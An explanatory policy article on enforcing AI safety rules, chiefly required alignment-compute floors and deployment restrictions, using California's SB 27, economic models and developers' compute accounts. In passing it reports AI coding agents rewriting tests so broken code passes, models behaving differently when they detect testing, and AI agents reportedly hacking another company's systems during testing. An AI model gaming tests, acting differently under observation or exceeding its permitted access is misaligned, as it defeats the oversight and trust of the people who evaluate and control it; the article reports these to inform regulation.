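# Enforcing domestic AI safety rules: required alignment spending and limits on which AI systems may be deployed

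## What the two kinds of rule are and what enforcing them involves

AI safety rules are legal duties that a government places on companies that build or use artificial intelligence, to prevent harm. Most existing rules concern disclosure. Two other kinds would control more of how a company runs. A *spending floor* requires a developer to devote a minimum share of its money, staff or computing power to alignment or safety research (at least a third of research budgets, in one prominent proposal). A *deployment restriction* forbids, delays or sets conditions on the use or release of certain kinds of AI system. Both would fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten of these companies in the United States.

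Supporters of both kinds of rule argue that a developer that stops to test a model, or moves staff to safety work, bears the expense alone and may fall behind a rival that does neither. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in Sacramento in December 2026. Adler said companies know of basic safety practices but don't follow them because none is willing to lose ground.

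The bill Adler was speaking for contains a rule of each kind. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. From July 2027 it would let California's Office of Emergency Services set a spending floor, a minimum amount of computing power that the largest developers must use for safety. From April 2027 it would also impose a waiting period on new models. For some time after last changing a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a developer could not use the model to automate its own frontier research, but could still train it further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who favour the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, point out in *Analyzing SB 27* that it does not yet fix the length of the wait. Mowshowitz (2026) also endorses the bill in *RTFB*,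 but would not have done so a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it poorly or too aggressively.

Other deployment restrictions apply to a type of system or a type of use. A bill in the US Congress would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). California's SB 947, which awaited the governor's decision in mid-September 2026, would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found no such ban in any other state. SB 947 would leave the software itself legal, and an inspector would have to look at the employer's decisions.

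### Inside one developer

Larkfield, an imaginary frontier developer, has 100,000 AI chips. These provide its *compute*, the computing power it uses to train, study and run models. It uses 50,000 chips for *capability research*, which makes models more able by training the next model and trying out better methods. It uses another 45,000 for *inference*, which is running finished models for customers, and 5,000 for *safety research*. These proportions are the reference case of an economic model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Real companies may use a larger share of their compute for research. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

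Safety research means any work that makes AI less likely to cause harm. One Larkfield team studies why its coding agent sometimes rewrites a test so that broken code appears to pass, and tries to train it not to. This is *alignment* work, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Other staff build filters against requests for help with weapons, or protect the model's weights from theft. Their work is safety research but not alignment, because a thief could still use a perfectly obedient model to cause harm. Most proposals use the wider term, so a company could meet a "safety" spending floor without adding any alignment researchers.

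Suppose a law requires Larkfield to devote at least 10 percent of its compute to alignment, which means moving 5,000 more chips to that work. If the chips come from inference, customers lose a ninth of their capacity. If they come from capability research, that research loses a tenth of its chips but only about 5 percent of its speed, on Gan's assumption that speed rises with the square root of compute. The requirement also grows with the company's compute, which doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so a constant 10 percent means 10,000 chips at the start and 20,000 six months later.

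Larkfield also has a cheaper option. It can find existing projects that together use 5,000 chips and bear some relation to safety, and report them as safety work without changing anything else. This is called *relabelling*, and it is the main reason a spending floor is harder to enforce than to write.

Enforcing the deployment restriction also requires deciding when deployment begins. Larkfield finishes a model in March, and its engineers immediately start using it to write code and run experiments, which is *internal deployment*. In June it opens the model to customers, which is *external deployment*. A law that covered only the June release would not apply to the three months in which the company was already using the model, perhaps with access to its most sensitive systems. SB 27's waiting period reverses the usual order, because customers could use the new model immediately while Larkfield's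 capability researchers continued using an older one.

### The five tasks of an enforcer

Under either kind of rule, the enforcing agency has to define what the law requires, observe what the company does, classify what it observes, prove a breach, and impose a consequence.

Much of defining a rule is deciding how to measure. If a rule counts compute, somebody must decide which compute counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan list cases with no obvious answer, including a training run that fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and the compute used to generate artificial training data. The first draft of SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Lifland and colleagues object that a company could choose the method, and the assignment of chips to tasks, that gives the smallest figure for research.

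Compute is easier to observe than most of what a software company does, because chips are physical, expensive and come from few suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out powers that a government could add in stages: advance notice of large training runs, usage reports from data centres, audits, and finally a release gate, under which a high-risk model needs the regulator's approval before deployment. Belfield also describes sending cryptographic challenges to chips at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects trade secrets but leaves the auditor unable to tell what the chip is being used for.

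Classification means identifying what compute is used for. Cloud providers can see whether a job is training or inference, Gan notes, but telling safety research from capability research is harder, and honest safety work can make a model more capable. How much classification an enforcer must do depends on the rule. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares several rules. A complete pause, with all compute serving customers, requires checking that no compute is used to train or improve a model. A lag on the models used for research requires knowing which model the researchers are running. Minimum shares for customers and safety require the enforcer to classify all of a developer's compute and look at what safety research the developer has published. A spending floor is therefore among the rules that require the enforcer to classify the most.

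Enforcing these rules requires evidence that will hold up in court. SB 27 would require developers to publish regular reports on how they allocate compute, but would not require independent verification until October 2028, eighteen months after its first limits begin. Lifland and colleagues add that the regulator could not conduct its own audits in the meantime. White reports that California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI, claiming that the company did not adequately secure and monitor models during testing, which led to its AI agents hacking the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike that case, a shortfall in safety spending would involve no outside victim or intrusion that others could see, and almost all the evidence would be in the company's own records.

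Fines are the most common penalty. Some countries can also suspend a service or, in certain cases, imprison people, according to an analysis by the research firm Omdia that the Cyprus Mail reported.

Vehicle emissions show what happens when one of these tasks, observing behaviour, fails. US law limited the nitrogen oxides that a diesel car could emit. A laboratory test measured them, and the Environmental Protection Agency could keep a failing model off the market. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test and ran the full pollution controls only while the test lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The limit was clearly defined and the penalties were heavy, but the violation went unpunished for about six years because the agency was observing the cars in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the high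 emissions by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on the road. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. AI models that recognise when they are being tested present a similar problem, even if nobody programmed them to do so.

Classification can fail just as badly, even when no one cheats. US fuel-economy rules long held light trucks to a looser standard than cars, and Chrysler's PT Cruiser counted as a light truck, though most buyers would have called it a car.

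If an agency succeeds at each of the five tasks nine times in ten, and the failures are independent, about 59 percent of breaches (0.9⁵) lead to a consequence. If it observes only one breach in ten, the figure is at most 10 percent, however well it performs the other four tasks. A larger fine can make up for some of the lost deterrence, but only if companies believe it will be imposed in that one case in ten.

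### Inputs, products and outcomes

A legislature can regulate a company's inputs, its products, or the outcomes of those products. For cars, an input rule would require manufacturers to spend a set share of revenue on cleaner engines. The emissions limit is a product rule. An outcome rule would make manufacturers pay for the illness that exhaust causes. In AI, the spending floor is an input rule and the deployment restriction is a product rule, provided that "product" includes models a company uses only internally. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was partly an outcome rule because it would have let the attorney general seek damages when a developer failed to take reasonable care and critical harm followed.

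Outcome rules match the aim of regulation most closely, but they take effect too late for the gravest risks. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047, defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A regulator could learn little from several years without such an incident about whether one was becoming more likely. Courts might also no longer exist to award damages if humans permanently lost control of an AI system.

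Product rules act earlier and require a judgment about what a model can do. Belfield observes that developers often learn this only after training, or even after deployment. Legislatures have therefore used training compute as an imperfect proxy for danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

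Inputs are the easiest to count, because an auditor can examine payrolls, invoices and chip inventories without deciding which models are dangerous. An input rule can apply to a whole company, which fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that regulation should cover large developers, identified for instance by their annual research spending, because the technical features of models change too fast for statutes to keep up. Input rules can also take effect before any harm occurs. In Gan's model, safety knowledge that a developer gains early lowers every later risk.

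The weakness of the spending floor is that a company could comply in full and produce very little safety. For Larkfield's 5,000 extra chips to make anyone safer, the research has to be good, its results have to carry over to the next model, and the company has to act on them. In Gan's model, shifting compute from customers to safety and spending more of the safety compute early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in another. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the period of rapid AI progress. The starting probabilities are assumptions, and Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario built from judgments about risk. The most important unknown is how much safety the extra compute produces, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that a regulator must commit itself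 before knowing this.

### The law in December 2026

The AI laws in force or about to take effect rely far more on disclosure and testing than on abstention.

| Law | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties phasing in | Abstention from listed uses, such as social scoring; testing and disclosure for the most capable general-purpose models |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure |
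| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Disclosure, and adherence to the developer's own published framework |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | Disclosure, and risk assessment for the largest models |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Testing and registration before the launch of public services that could sway opinion |

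California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. New York's RAISE Act is similar, with duties that include disclosure filings, published risk documents and incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York allows 72 hours for an incident report, while California's deadlines vary with severity, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Laws of this kind help a regulator observe companies but let each company decide how much safety work to do.

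None of the five contains a spending floor, and no country or state appears to have one in force. The US Congress has not enacted one either. In August 2026, a tracker of selected federal AI legislation by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent. The nearest thing to a floor is the power that SB 27 would give California's Office of Emergency Services, but the legislature does not begin work on its 2027 bills in earnest until 4 January.

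## Setting a required level of alignment spending

### Why a developer may spend too little

A company deciding how much alignment research to do weighs the cost against its own gains. Suppose Larkfield, an AI company, considers a project that costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of expected harm. Most of that harm would fall on people who have no dealings with Larkfield, and rivals would learn from the results. Larkfield expects to gain only $4 million, from more loyal customers and fewer lawsuits, so it turns the project down. A required minimum level of alignment spending would push it towards projects like this.

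But Larkfield would gain something from the project, so the case for a floor depends on how much safety work companies would pay for anyway. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this using a simple market model. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider decides how much safety training to pay for, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, cost the firms money but cost the provider nothing directly. The provider gains from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model.

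The provider may underinvest because bargaining gives it only part of that extra value. If the firms pay a flat subscription and also do some safety training themselves, the provider collects φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times as much safety data as would be best for the industry as a whole. φ is the provider's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its safety data carry over to the firms' tasks, both between 0 and 1. If both are one half, the provider collects a quarter of the best amount. Competition, meanwhile, tends to drive the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. On this account, a legal minimum should apply to the provider rather than the firms.

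In Tsoy's model, a moderate minimum raises the industry's total profit, but a strict one can cost the provider more than it earns in fees and drive it out of the market. The model has only one provider, assumes perfect enforcement and covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risk. It therefore probably understates the shortfall in alignment spending, since a travel agency has little reason to pay a higher fee to protect people who will never use its chatbot.

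### Paying for safety instead of requiring it

A government could also make safety research cheaper for developers, or pay someone else to do it. Tsoy finds that fines and audits raise safety investment without public money but reduce companies' profits, while subsidies raise both investment and profits but require public money. A tax credit is the simplest subsidy. Larkfield's project costs $10 million and earns the company $4 million, so a credit would have to cover 60 percent of the cost to change the company's decision. The regular US federal research credit is 20 percent.

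A credit also rewards work that a company would have done anyway. If Larkfield already spends $500 million a year on safety research, it would receive $300 million from a 60 percent credit even if it started no new projects. The US research credit reduces this waste by covering only spending above a base amount. Like a spending floor, a credit requires somebody to decide what counts as safety research, and the company gets more money if it relabels other work as safety research.

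A levy avoids that problem when collecting the money, because the government taxes chips or compute, which it can measure without knowing what the chips are doing. It then gives the money to universities, nonprofits or its own institutes. Gan points out that the economist Charles Jones ends a 2025 paper on AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, should fund safety research. But outside researchers often cannot see a developer's newest models or training methods, and the developer has no duty to use what those researchers find.

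Funding from general taxation has the same drawback and has so far been small. The Alignment Project, a grant programme that the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025, began with about £15 million, less than a tenth of what Anthropic appears to spend on safety compute in three months.

Some schemes combine a floor with a levy, so that a company either spends the required amount or pays the difference. Australia did this for workplace training from 1990 to 1994. Employers above a certain size had to spend at least 1 percent of payroll (later 1.5 percent) on training or pay the shortfall to the tax office. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a similar option that would let a developer meet its minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits. This would suit a company with plenty of chips and few safety researchers. It would not help with research that requires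 access to the developer's own unreleased models, and the need for that research is the strongest reason to prefer a floor to a levy.

### The proposed levels

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers proposed the best-known figure in an open paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, and repeated the figure in *Science* in May 2024. The figure reflected a view that safety deserved effort on a scale comparable to capability research, and was not derived from an estimate of what the necessary research would cost. "Safety and ethical use" is also a broader category than safety research, which is itself broader than alignment.

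OpenAI had made a narrower promise in July 2023, to use a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" for aligning superintelligence over the next four years. That fixed the amount while the company's total kept growing. If OpenAI's compute had only doubled each year, a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been 1.25 percent of the total after four years.

The pledge did not last that long. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for compute, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI had not published a schedule for providing the compute, and nobody outside the company had the power to demand one.

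The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed the most detailed scheme in August 2026. Developers would use at least 25 percent of their compute for safety research and at least 70 percent to serve outside customers, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. They would have to publish the results of the safety research. The safety minimum would start near 5 percent, low enough to do little damage even if companies used all of it for capability research. The government would adjust the details until the work seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress, and then raise the minimum. The group also recommends running pilots now, at 5 to 20 percent.

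Most of the slowdown in this scheme comes from the 70 percent minimum. The 25 percent safety minimum alone, if taken entirely from capability research, would cut that research at Larkfield from 50,000 chips to 30,000. On Gan's square-root assumption, the research would then run at about 77 percent of its original speed. Both minimums together would leave it with 5,000 chips and 32 percent of its original speed. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would itself advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which would raise the speed to 45 percent.

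The 25 percent is therefore part of a plan to slow AI development, whereas Bengio and colleagues wanted more safety work however fast AI developed. The California agency setting the minimum under SB 27 would have to decide which aim to pursue.

### Choosing the unit and the base

The agency would also have to decide what to count. Money is the most familiar unit, and it covers salaries, chips and outside grants. But companies divide their costs differently, and outsiders see little detail. The research group Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of three AI companies but could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest.

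Staff are easy to count, and requiring a minimum number of alignment researchers would at least ensure that somebody was doing the work, though not that they had any chips to do it with. Headcount also becomes a worse measure of effort as AI systems do more of the research.

Compute is the scarcest resource in a frontier company, so a company can't easily meet a required minimum share of it with a token effort. But this requirement favours research that uses a lot of compute. Suppose Larkfield employs 1,000 researchers, and 50 of them study the theory of how neural networks acquire goals, using 100 chips. They are 5 percent of its research staff but use only 0.1 percent of its compute. Larkfield would get almost no credit for their work, so it would have a reason to prefer large experiments.

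Counting compute also requires choosing whether to measure it in chips, operations or dollars. A company could meet a quota of chips by giving its safety team the oldest ones. A quota of operations would prevent that, because older chips perform fewer operations and would count for less. Dollars are simplest to audit, but the company would have to put a price on chips it already owns.

The spending from which a floor is calculated matters as much as the unit. Let *c* be spending on capability research, *s* spending on safety research and *i* spending on serving customers. A floor of one third of research spending means *s* ≥ (*c* + *s*)/3, or *s* ≥ *c*/2. Each extra $2 spent on capability research then requires another $1 for safety, while spending more on serving customers does not raise the floor. A floor of one quarter of total spending means *s* ≥ (*c* + *s* + *i*)/4, or *s* ≥ (*c* +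 *i*)/3, so each extra $3 spent on capability research or serving customers requires another $1 for safety.

Setting required alignment spending as a share of a company's research spending puts the burden on the activity that produces more dangerous models, but it gives the company a reason to book research as product development or customer service. Using a share of total spending removes most of that incentive, though it also charges companies for work that does not make models more capable.

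Basing the requirement on a narrower category of spending, such as training compute, would make it much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. A requirement of one third would come to about $1.67 billion if it applied to all research compute, but about $167 million if it applied only to final training runs.

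Even total compute can be disputed when a cloud company sells access to a developer's models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute behind such sales and books all the revenue. Until 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute behind its cloud partners' sales and booked only a fifth of the revenue. If two developers each used $4 billion of compute directly and $1 billion through cloud partners, a 25 percent floor would require $1.25 billion from one that accounted as Anthropic does and $1 billion from one that followed OpenAI's old practice. A law would need its own definition of total compute, both because accounting practices differ and because a developer may be unable to move a partner's chips to research.

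### What the proposals would have required of Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough calculation. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October, ahead of a planned sale of shares. Anthropic had compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion and revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that less than a third of the compute spending went on serving customers.

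According to more detailed figures that Gan takes from the filing, compute expense was $5.56 billion in the second quarter. Over the half-year, paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of compute expense, and at least 73 percent went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Anthropic has separately estimated, using best-effort labels from a single week, that about 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety.

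If the 73 percent also holds for the second quarter and all of it is research, research compute comes to $4.06 billion. The second assumption is certainly too generous, because that share also includes free users and internal use. With that figure, the proposals compare as follows.

| Rule | Safety compute in the quarter | Multiple of present level |
|---|---|---|
| Present level, 6% of research compute | $0.24 billion | 1 |
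| 5% of all compute | $0.28 billion | 1.1 |
| 20% of all compute | $1.11 billion | 4.6 |
| One third of research compute | $1.35 billion | 5.6 |
| 25% of all compute | $1.39 billion | 5.7 |

A 5 percent minimum would have required hardly any change in spending, so it would have served more to test the reporting system than to increase research.

The last two rows are nearly equal only because Anthropic devotes so much of its compute to research. Gan cites an estimate that about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research. For a company with that split, a third of research compute is 17 percent of total compute, well below the 25 percent rule.

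Small drafting choices can also change the requirement by hundreds of millions of dollars. If "a third" means a third of capability research alone, excluding safety, Anthropic's requirement falls from $1.35 billion to $1.01 billion. The accounting period has a similar effect. Subtracting the second quarter from the half-year leaves $3.39 billion for the first quarter, so a 25 percent floor based on the previous quarter's expense would have required $0.85 billion instead of $1.39 billion. The $1.39 billion figure equals Anthropic's entire compute expense in the second quarter of 2025.

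Reaching 25 percent would have required moving about $1.15 billion of compute to safety that quarter. Paying customers used at most $1.50 billion of compute, so taking the full amount from them would have cut their service by at least three quarters. Taking it from capability research instead would have cut the compute for that research by 30 percent and, on the square-root assumption, slowed the research by about 16 percent.

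### Where the compute should come from, and when

Gan's model is an attempt to work out which source is better. It follows one developer from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The developer starts with Larkfield's division of compute.

In every month there is some chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Gan writes this hazard as

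hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*)

where *F* is how capable the models are and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The term *h* is the danger of having models of that capability in use for a month, and *k* is the danger of each step towards a stronger one. Slowing down prolongs exposure to *h* but does not change the total danger from *k*. Safety knowledge reduces both, and adding 0.69 to *S* halves all later hazard. If *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an *H* of 1.386, and halving *H* would bring the probability down to 50 percent.

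Half of the developer's initial rate of safety learning requires no dedicated compute, because it comes from activities such as studying models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share. Starting from a 5 percent share, doubling it to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only 21 percent, and raising it to 25 percent speeds up learning by 62 percent.

Suppose a regulator takes all the extra safety compute from customer services and limits the loss of those services to 11.5 percent. The developer can then keep safety research at 14.8 percent of compute throughout, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. For the same loss of services, allocating more of the safety compute early lowers the probability further. It falls to 52 percent if safety gets 25.8 percent of compute until the models are three tenths of the way to the endpoint,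 and 5 percent after that. The full reduction, to 51 percent, requires a twelve-stage schedule in which safety's share starts at more than a third of compute and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point.

Early alignment spending is more effective partly because safety knowledge gained sooner reduces risk for more of the remaining months. It also takes less service away from customers, since the company has fewer chips at the start and each chip runs a weaker model. The result depends partly on assuming that the danger ends when AI reaches the endpoint and that safety learning depends on the share of compute spent on it rather than the amount.

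In Gan's model, the best spending floor starts high and falls over time, while the AI Futures Project proposes one that starts low and rises. The two are compatible if the low stage ends before the point where Gan's model begins, when AI fully automates software engineering. The AI Futures Project wants strict limits by then. A government that started its pilot only at that point would hold the floor at 5 percent during the months when safety spending was most valuable.

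Taking the compute from capability research instead delays each new level of capability, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up first. At a safety share of 14.8 percent, each additional chip taken from research removes 25 percent more hazard than one taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available once capability research is finished. If customers could use all those chips immediately, they lose a lot by waiting, and taking the compute from customers does less harm. Otherwise, capability research should contribute too.

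When research uses more than 64 percent of a developer's compute, losing a little of it causes so little delay that taking compute from research does less harm than taking it from customers in either case. Anthropic's 73 percent is above that threshold, and Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. But the 73 percent could include enough compute for free users and internal use that the true research share is below 64 percent. Larger floors also favour taking compute from research, because each further cut to customers' compute hurts them more than the last.

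Most of these numbers rest on assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the judgment that good regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 percent all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates from it how productive safety research would have to be. The model is therefore not independent evidence that safety research works, or that the group's 25 percent is the right level. Gan also assumes the initial division of compute, the square-root returns and a tenfold rise in research speed by the endpoint. The six-month doubling time for compute matches the growth in Anthropic's spending in the year to mid-2026, which was unusually fast.

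The final probability of catastrophe depends most on the assumption that the danger ends at the endpoint. Gan also examines a fixed rule that a regulator could adopt before knowing how safety research works, again reducing customers' services by 11.5 percent. If the danger continues past the endpoint, that rule leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent.

The choice of percentage is less sensitive to assumptions about how safety research works than the risk itself is. Gan tested the fixed rule on 13 versions of how that research might work. In the ten where safety work did not advance capability, the rule came within 0.15 percentage points of the best rule of its kind that a fully informed regulator could have chosen. In the other three, where it did, the gap reached 5.9 points. A regulator setting a floor would therefore benefit from finding out how much the required research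 also speeds up capability work.

### How much spending is worthwhile

Gan chose the 11.5 percent sacrifice as a policy setting, and the model does not show whether a larger one would be justified. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) addresses that question. Jones starts from the sums people accept in exchange for small risks of death. In the United States, preventing one death is commonly valued at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

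These comparisons assume that the spending removes all the risk. Jones's model allows for spending that removes only part of it, with diminishing returns. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be worthwhile, even for people who care nothing about future generations. For the United States, that is about $300 billion. A floor of 25 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, at its second-quarter rate, would be $5.6 billion a year, or $56 billion for ten companies of the same size.

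By this measure all the proposed floors are modest. But the calculation depends on how much risk each dollar removes. If further spending removes very little, the worthwhile amount is small however much people value their lives. Safety research may also be unable to use much more money quickly. To comply with a 25 percent floor within one quarter, Anthropic would have had to find good uses for nearly six times its present safety compute, with much the same researchers. A floor that rose in steps, on dates announced years ahead, would give companies time to hire and train people, but it would give up some of the early spending that is most effective in Gan's model.

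## Checking that the spending goes to alignment

Whatever percentage a government chooses, someone has to decide which of a developer's projects count as alignment work. An inspector can catch a company that relabels clearly unrelated spending, such as its canteen budget, as alignment spending. Most relabelling is harder to catch because the work does have some connection with safety.

### Work with two purposes

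Projects that make a model both safer and more useful are the hardest to classify. Training from human feedback is the standard example. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and engineers then train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method partly for safety, to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula. It also made models much easier to sell. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year.

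Such a project is meant both to improve safety and to make a better product, so its purpose doesn't settle how to classify it. A better test is whether the company would have done the work without the law. But only the company knows that, and it has a reason to say it wouldn't have, so that the work counts toward the required spending.

Suppose again that the law requires Larkfield to use 10 percent of its 100,000 chips for alignment. Larkfield reports five projects that together use 12,000 chips.

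| Project | Chips | Most natural label | Where auditors could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking inside a model for signs that it is deceiving its user | 1,000 | Safety | Little disagreement, unless the same signs help engineers find faults in training |
| Training a new assistant from human feedback | 4,000 | Both | Whether to count all of it, half or none |
| Running filters that block requests for help with weapons | 2,000 | Safety | Whether it is alignment, and whether running a filter is research |
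| Building an AI agent that designs and runs alignment experiments | 3,000 | Both | Whether the agent will also run capability experiments |
| Training a larger coding model, because better code has fewer dangerous faults | 2,000 | Capability | Little disagreement |

A lenient auditor rejects only the coding model, counts 10,000 chips and finds that Larkfield exactly meets the requirement. A strict auditor accepts only the first project and counts 1,000. A third leaves out the filters and the coding model and counts half of each mixed project, for a total of 4,500. All three read the same records, and none makes an obvious mistake. If the law let the auditor decide what counts, Larkfield's safety share could be anything from 1 to 10 percent.

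The agent in the fourth row is the hardest to judge because its classification depends on what Larkfield does later. An auditor can read the agent's code and see that it has run only alignment experiments so far, but the code doesn't show whether Larkfield's managers plan to lend it to the capability team in the spring.

Invoices don't help much either. Gan quotes Anthropic's registration statement, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026). If a company buys compute in bulk and divides it up afterwards, its purchase contracts don't show how much goes to alignment. The same chip can run a safety experiment in the morning and a capability experiment in the afternoon, so the auditor has to examine individual jobs.

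At Google and Meta, an auditor would first have to separate frontier AI from everything else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Google DeepMind shares the other half with systems such as video recommendation. Third-party estimates for Meta in mid-2025 suggest an about even split between frontier AI and recommendation systems. A filter that keeps violent videos out of recommendations does nothing to align a frontier model, but a company could try to count it as alignment spending because it is a kind of safety work.

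### What developers can measure now

Anthropic has come closest to publishing the figure that a spending floor would require. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The estimate that safety work used 6 percent of research compute comes from these measurements and covers 13–20 July. AI-driven research used about 12 percent that week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

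The exercise shows that a developer can sort its compute by purpose, at least roughly and when it wants to. But the company did the labelling itself, and small errors matter. If research compute is about $4 billion a quarter, moving 2 percent of it into or out of the safety category changes reported safety spending by $80 million, or a third.

One week is also a short sample. Suppose safety takes 4 percent of Larkfield's research compute in an ordinary week and 12 percent in the one week in four when the company tests a new model. The average is 6 percent, but a one-week report would show either 4 or 12 percent, and Larkfield could choose which week to report.

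IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the measurements, includes Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so its share of compute does not directly measure the company's total effort on safety. To measure automation, the report says, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy, with 378 categories at the most specific level. It then used Claude to study how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model to grade how far AI had taken over the work. A similar process could classify projects for a spending floor, but an auditor would want to use a model that the audited company had not trained.

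Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like these. They would have about as much access as its internal risk-assessment teams.

### Evidence from older spending rules

Governments have long rewarded or required types of spending, such as research, that companies can relabel other expenses as. One of the best studies of this relabelling concerns a Chinese tax break. From 2008, companies that qualified as high-technology enterprises paid corporate tax at 15 percent instead of 25. To qualify, a company had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development, which was 6 percent for small companies, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for large ones. A large company with sales of 300 million yuan and taxable profits of 30 million therefore needed to spend 9 million on research to save 3 million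 in tax. If it had spent only 8 million, it could get the whole saving by relabelling 1 million of other spending as research.

In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found from tax records that unusually many companies reported research spending just above the threshold for their size. Chinese accounts put research under administrative expenses, and other administrative expenses dropped at the same thresholds, as one would expect if companies were relabelling ordinary office costs as research. The researchers estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported research spending.

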